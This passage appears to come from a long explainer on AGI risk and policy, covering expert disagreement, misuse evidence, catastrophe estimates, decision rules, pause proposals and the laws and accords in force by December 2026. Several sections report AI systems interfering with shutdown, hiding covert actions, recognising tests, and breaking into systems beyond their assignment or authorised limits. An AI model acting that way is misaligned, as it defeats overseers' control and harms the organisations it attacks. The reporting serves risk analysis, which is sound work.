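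Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstruct the rest of LeCun's reasoning from a podcast interview. He expects AI to improve gradually, which would give engineers time to fix problems as they appear. He also expects advances to spread quickly through the industry, so that no single system stays far ahead. If one AI tried to manipulate people, their own AI assistants would filter its messages as a spam filter does. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a guest on the same podcast, compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that its extremely complex software would have to stay free of errors for a century or more while modifying itself.

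Yampolskiy sets a standard of provable perfection that no technology meets. Aircraft software doesn't meet it, but investigators learn from crashes and make later flights safer. His argument therefore works only if people might not recover from a single AI error. LeCun assumes that errors will stay small enough to learn from, and that the rival AIs he expects to keep one another in check wouldn't cooperate against people or share the same faults.

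### What tests of misaligned behaviour have found

Researchers have looked for early signs of these problems in systems too weak to take over. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of problems and told them to allow a shutdown if one came. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. Palisade suspected that training on mathematics and programming had rewarded models for getting round obstacles, which would explain the behaviour without assuming that the models wanted to survive.

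In the same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained o3 to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's output also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, which accounted for some of the improvement.

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for a version of GPT-6 Astra without its usual cyber safeguards. According to The Next Web, without being asked to, the model successfully attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, Reuters reported that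 OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Companies also publish assessments of how well their models are aligned. Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview called it the best-aligned model the company had produced, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk of any so far. Both can be true, because if a new model misbehaves half as often per task as its predecessor but users give it ten times as many important tasks, serious incidents become five times as common.

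These results make Carlsmith's third premise more plausible than it looked in 2021, since developers who wanted to keep their models within limits failed to do so. They also count against his fourth premise, because they show that a company will sometimes hold back a valuable product.

These results don't show that any model has a lasting goal of gaining power. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task may have no aim beyond the task, and METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack mainly wanted to find out how the test would score them. Test designers often create a conflict deliberately, for example by giving a model a strict goal and an obstacle, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. No test has shown that an AI could hold on to power against people trying to take it back, which the fifth premise requires.

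Good results prove less than they seem to as well. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent tests, its true rate could still be about 0.3%, because

$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

At that rate, a model that handled a million tasks a day would misbehave on 3,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, a thousand clean results may show only how it behaves when it detects signs of testing.

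### Biological and cyber misuse

Making an AI obedient does not reduce the danger from people with bad intentions. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence is dangerous in itself, even when it is aligned. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while humans have existed for about 300,000 and can already destroy themselves. The comparison is selective, because countless species without general intelligence have died out, but only humans have built weapons that could end their own species.

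AI could make such weapons available to more people. In biology, a novice with AI might be able to do what used to require years of training. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted laboratory tasks. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (about 5%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (about 7%) in the other group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a combined estimate put its success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the other group. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

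The result counts against the claim that chatbots had already turned novices into competent laboratory workers by mid-2025. Much of the difficulty was probably in the hands-on work, which a written answer doesn't teach. The trial provides little evidence about the much stronger models of 2026, for which no comparable trial exists, or about how much AI would help people who already had laboratory training.

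Evidence of cyber misuse is stronger, because a language model can carry out the whole task. AISI built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%.

A success rate of 30% would be useless in a payroll system, but an attacker can try again. Ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

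$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

The unreliability that makes businesses slower to adopt AI is therefore less of an obstacle to criminals. But nobody was defending AISI's network. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the staff and make the other nine harder. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, though a small hospital may take months to install a fix.

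Restricting who can use a model reduces misuse but can't eliminate it while capable models are free to download. Restrictions also concentrate access among fewer people, which makes it easier for a small group to [seize power with AI](#).

### Published probabilities of catastrophe

Estimates of the overall risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred. AI Impacts asked researchers about this risk in its 2023 survey. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where it asked superforecasters and experts to estimate various risks and try to change one another's minds. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, discusses the results and gives its author's estimate.

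| Who | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.4% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 1% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | The same | 5%, then more than 10% |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14% |
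| Author of *The Extinction Tournament* | AI causes human extinction | 33% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods | Close to certain |

The estimates differ partly because the questions differ. Extinction is a narrower outcome than disempowerment, and a forecast for 2070 allows less time than one for 2100. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that somebody builds superintelligence, while the other forecasters don't. When Good Judgment asked superforecasters about catastrophe by 2200 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070, their figure rose from 1% to 6%.

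Estimates of the same outcome can change with the wording of the question. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate was 5% for AI advances causing human extinction or severe disempowerment, but 10% when the question specified that people's inability to control AI would be the cause. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two questions, and the added detail probably made the danger easier to picture.

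The superforecasters' good record on short-term questions is as weak a guide here as it is to the date of AGI. The tournament also ended before ChatGPT was released. A participant who commented on Carlsmith's post wrote that "barely any arguing happened" in their group, so the low figures may not reflect much engagement with the case for concern. Experts have their own bias, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to make a career of studying its risks. Carlsmith says this of himself and his friends.

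These numbers are judgements, since there are no past cases of superintelligence to calculate a rate from. They still show that many of the people who build AI put the chance of a disaster far above what any regulator would accept from an aircraft or a power station.

### Where the two sides part

To find out what the disagreement is about, Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, and two people checked a sample of the results. The researchers found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one to find the premises that contradict each other.

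Among the guests of one podcast, about 40% of the underlying contradictions were over causes, such as whether a misaligned AI would resist correction, and 26% were over forecasts. Both shares were well above what the mix of premises in the arguments would predict. Present facts accounted for 19% and values for only 11%. These guests aren't a fair sample of experts, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be why they hold a view. But an earlier project, in which optimists and pessimists about AI spent months discussing the question, also traced most of their disagreement to forecasts and causes.

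This fits the pattern in Carlsmith's table, where the superforecasters disagreed with him most about what people would do once things began to go wrong. Evidence could in principle narrow such a disagreement. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable, and Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute mainly to whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from its failures. Slower progress would support LeCun on the first point. The second is harder to test, because every failure that people survive looks like evidence that they can recover, even if a later one would cause the extinction Yampolskiy fears.

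## How should decisions be made while so much is uncertain?

A government preparing for AGI doesn't know when it will arrive, what it will be able to do or how people will respond to it. Uncertainty about dates matters most for measures that take years to set up, such as a team of inspectors who can test frontier models. Uncertainty about abilities makes it hard to choose which dangers to prepare for, since a model that outperforms experts at hacking may be little help in a biology laboratory. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20%.

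Society's response is even harder to predict, partly because forecasts influence it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. Chip makers came to treat this pace as a target, because a company that fell behind it would lose to its competitors. A widely believed forecast of AGI by 2030 could likewise attract the investment that makes it come true, or prompt laws that stop it from coming true.

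History offers few comparable cases. *Economic Transformations* (Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, 2005) counts 24 general-purpose technologies since the domestication of plants, none of which ended civilisation. Even if AGI were a random draw from the same group, that record would be consistent with a true risk of up to about 12%, because a 12% risk per technology would still leave about a 5% chance of no catastrophe in 24 cases ($0.88^{24} \approx 0.05$). AGI also differs from everything on the list, because no earlier technology could do most intellectual work.

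More data may not soon settle whether AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field lacks shared standards for what would count as evidence, so experts could go on disagreeing until AGI arrives. This is deep uncertainty, in which people can't agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025 by about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them no time to act.

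The dilemma is worse when policy is slow. Suppose a law takes two years to pass and inspectors need another year of training. If METR's time horizon doubled every four months over those three years, it would double nine times and grow 512-fold. Rules written for agents that can complete tasks that take a person a day would take effect when agents could complete tasks that take a person about two working years.

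Acting too early has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues mention that large companies can afford paperwork that start-ups can't, that limiting freely available models leaves power with a few companies, and that some restrictions weaken defensive uses of AI. Some of these drawbacks can't be measured, because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted.

Some measures ease the dilemma by producing evidence. If developers have to report serious incidents, for instance, a government learns whether stricter rules are necessary, and it can easily drop the requirement if they aren't.

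### Four decision rules

The table below compares three policies. Its costs are invented, in arbitrary units, and include both the policy itself and any harm that follows. Basic preparation means hiring experts, testing models and collecting incident reports. Full preparation adds strict licensing, which also delays useful products. Regret is a policy's cost minus the cost of the best policy for that scenario.

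| Policy | Cost if AGI comes soon | Cost if AGI comes late | Expected cost at a 10% chance of "soon" | Expected cost at a 40% chance of "soon" | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 55 |
| Basic preparation | 60 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Full preparation | 45 | 50 | 49.5 | 48 | 50 |

A planner who minimises expected loss weights each possible loss by its probability. Waiting is best if the chance of early AGI is below 20%, basic preparation is best between 20% and about 73%, and full preparation is best above that. This rule uses all the available information, but experts' estimates of the probability range from well below 20% to well above it. A very large possible loss can also dominate the result. If the loss from waiting when AGI came soon were 10,000 instead of 100, waiting would be best only if the chance of early AGI were below about 0.1%. Sarma and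 colleagues warn that arguments of this kind can justify almost any spending on precaution.

A strictly precautionary planner ignores probabilities and chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case cost. That policy is full preparation, which never costs more than 50. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that every option carries some serious risk, including doing without a technology. A ban on advanced AI, for example, might prevent the discovery of a drug that would have stopped a pandemic.

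Minimising the largest regret leads to basic preparation, which is never more than 15 units worse than the best choice. This rule also needs no probabilities, but its result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes a total ban that would cost 5 if AGI were coming soon and 200 if it weren't. The ban has by far the largest regret, at 200. But it lowers the best possible cost in the "soon" scenario from 45 to 5, which raises the largest regret of basic preparation from 15 to 55. The rule then selects full preparation, whose largest regret is still 50.

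In robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND helped to develop, planners first decide how high a cost they would tolerate, then look for a policy that stays within that limit across many scenarios. Both kinds of preparation stay within a limit of 70, but only full preparation stays within 50. Neither stays within 40, so the planners would have to devise something better, such as basic preparation with a plan to expand it quickly after a warning. The method's weakness is that somebody has to choose the limit, and people with different values will choose different ones.

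### RAND's advice on triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend the robust approach, beginning with investments that are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through a method nobody has thought of yet. These include technical experts in government, the ability to test models, systems for tracking progress, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only for some dates, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or a wait-and-see policy on jobs if it isn't.

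Different decisions should depend on different signals. Before a model is released, security measures have to respond to what it can do. Job policies can wait for economic data, as long as governments set up retraining programmes and benefit systems years in advance. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make governments reconsider any plan based on late AGI: AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first may be close. METR put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at one working week. If that horizon doubles every four months, it would reach three weeks in a little over six months. But METR's figure is for a 50% success rate, and Sarma and colleagues don't specify a rate or say who would measure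 it.

They advise against making such triggers automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them changed policy much on its own. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. The advice is reasonable, but following it lets officials explain away every warning. A government could instead commit to a procedure, such as an independent review within 30 days and a public explanation if it decides to do nothing.

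Forecasts would also be more useful to governments if they were conditional. A minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular law would make it less likely. If AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, much of this preparation won't be ready. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest starting with whatever can be done fastest.

### What delay costs

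Waiting for safer AI also leads to deaths if AI could have prevented them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and the paper assumes that a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let $x$ be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. Launching it at once raises their life expectancy if

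$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any $x$ below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People may be able to choose a date, though, and safety research could reduce the risk in the meantime. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ be the yearly death rate now, $m_1 = 1/1400$ the rate after a successful launch, and $\lambda$ the rate at which research reduces the risk. In this model, life expectancy is highest if people launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

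$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + \lambda}$$

At higher risks, the extra safety from waiting is worth more than the lives lost to ordinary causes. At lower risks it is worth less. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, $\lambda$ is about 0.105 and $p^*$ is about 19%. If it halves the risk every year, $p^*$ is about 3%. These are some of the waiting times in Bostrom's paper:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
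|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the initial risk is 50%, the longest wait is justified when research progresses at a moderate pace, because fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary and waiting on very slow research achieves almost nothing.

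The results depend on values as well as facts. With an initial risk of 50% and no safety progress, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best choice is never to launch. If they also expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

In his more detailed models, Bostrom separates the time before AGI is possible from the time after. He expects safety research to progress fastest once there is a real system to test. The best strategy in these models is therefore often to develop that system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it.

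He also replaces the fixed date with a policy that depends on safety tests. In his example, a system with a catastrophe risk of $r$ fails each test with probability $r$. If the risk stayed constant, a system with an 80% risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, compared with 51% for a system with a 20% risk and 73% for one with a 10% risk. Such tests are good at catching very dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing a 20% risk from a 10% one.

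The argument for speed depends heavily on leaving out future generations. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found even very long delays can be worthwhile for their sake if they reduce the risk of extinction. The argument also depends on people continuing to die at today's rate. If ordinary medicine halved that rate, the acceptable risk in the 10% case would fall from about 19% to 10%. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

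The people who decide may also accept more risk than humanity should. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which modeled the same trade-off earlier, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more. For example, a sick 70-year-old who runs an AI company has much less to lose than a child.

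### Resilience or a ban

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually like other technologies, want governments to prepare for harm without trying to control who has powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend measures such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, funding research on risks and helping defenders use AI. For instance, a company that makes synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps regardless of whether a criminal got the design from a chatbot or a textbook.

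They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers. The knowledge needed to build it spreads easily, so enforcement would have to be intrusive, and the restriction would leave everyone dependent on the same few companies. LeCun has a similar concern and considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger, according to the Washington State broadcaster TVW.

Most resilience measures, like basic preparation in the table above, cost fairly little and help in many scenarios. But Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition and open models, which anyone can download, and they acknowledge that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. Resilience also works only if people survive the first failures and learn from them, and those who fear loss of control doubt that people would do either.

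People with that fear tend to want development to slow or stop. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, propose a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading companies did not pause. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it can be made safe. Many AI researchers also favour restraint. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

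US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, it would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist and create a cabinet-level agency. The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. It lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and a new version would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

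Opponents of a pause often argue that China would go ahead anyway. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move development into secret military projects. A pause on training could also end in a sudden jump in capability. If hardware and algorithms kept improving at the rates given earlier, the same money would buy about 20 times ($4.5^2$) as much effective compute after a two-year pause.

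An international ban would avoid some of these problems but worsen others. States that cheat would gain an advantage if enforcement were loose, but strict enforcement would need a powerful global authority and might make a temporary ban permanent. Bostrom thinks a limited agreement might be more practical, such as one in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

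A government can build resilience and pursue a pause at the same time, for example by improving hospital security while it negotiates a treaty. The two approaches conflict mainly over open models. Releasing them helps defenders and prevents a few companies from controlling AI, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### Binding laws

By December 2026 there were some binding rules for frontier models, but most of the measures aimed at superintelligence were voluntary.

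| Measure | Legally binding? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Yes | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Yes | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | No | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |
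| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | Agreed in September 2026 |
| US–China understanding on military AI | No | Announced in November 2026, without a written text |
| Pauses by AI companies | No | Each company decides when to start and stop |

Sector regulators and regulators of general-purpose models cover different parts of the problem. A medicines regulator can judge whether a diagnostic tool harms patients, but it has no authority over how the developer trained the underlying model. A regulator of general-purpose models can make the developer fix a fault for every customer at once, but it can't anticipate every use. If several industries use the same faulty model, whoever receives reports about that model is also more likely than any one sector's regulator to connect the mistakes.

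The EU AI Act combines both approaches, with rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices, and separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

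A fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's $10^{25}$-operation model in two years with about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations, well below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold or add individual models to the list, but only after it notices the problem.

American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. California's penalties are at most $1 million per violation, while a company with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion under the EU rules, which gives it a much stronger financial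 reason to comply with them.

Neither state law requires developers to get permission to train a model. TVW reports that Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. His administration relies instead on a voluntary arrangement in which developers let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release.

### The White House accord

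On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The same day, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". American officials now say "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the accord's title doesn't mean that it covers only systems far beyond human ability.

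The signatories of the AI accord met US officials on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will check that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

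These commitments address a weakness, since OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset the company. The accord also has no legal force, so a company can ignore the findings. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) notes that Trump called the accord morally binding. The federal Super Intelligence Force, which he created in October under the intelligence chief Jay Clayton, is tasked with keeping America ahead in AI, so it may be reluctant to slow a company down.

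A voluntary promise can still have some legal effect. American consumer law forbids companies from deceiving the public, so a company that advertised an audit it had never carried out could face a penalty. But the law wouldn't stop a company from openly withdrawing its promise.

### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are nearly identical, except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "Super Intelligence". The next exchange was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before Trump met Xi Jinping, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said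 the talks would aim to prevent misunderstandings and share good practice in testing advanced models (*Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Mint).

An incident channel could be useful even between rivals. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick message might persuade Beijing that it wasn't a deliberate attack. But the company would first have to recognise the agents as its own, which OpenAI was slow to do in July.

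Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Xi said more generally that the two countries should ensure AI remains under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

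*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how the understanding will work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean very little in practice. An officer who had to approve 100 targets an hour would have 36 seconds for each and would probably accept most of the machine's recommendations. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a weapon's software waits for a person's approval.

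The talks haven't ended the competition. Three days before the summit, the American government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

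### Pauses by the companies

AI companies have also stopped some work voluntarily. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and halted outside cyber tests. In September, after another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with software tools, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Epoch later tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause didn't delay new models for long.

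These pauses show that companies can stop quickly when they want to. They resemble what Bostrom calls "burning a lead", in which the leading developer uses its advantage to take extra precautions. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends automatically once a competitor catches up. But the lead has to be long enough, and GPT-6 Astra's lead of less than two months is far shorter than many of the waits in Bostrom's table.

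Competition also makes it hard for companies to keep promises to pause, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The other steps depend on rivals and governments. Companies that agree to slow down together may also need legal protection, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Mark Zuckerberg suggested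 that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had independently delayed a model over safety concerns.

Evaluators inside AI companies would make a coordinated pause easier to trust. They could check whether the chips were idle and whether a training run had restarted under another name, so competitors wouldn't have to rely on each other's word.
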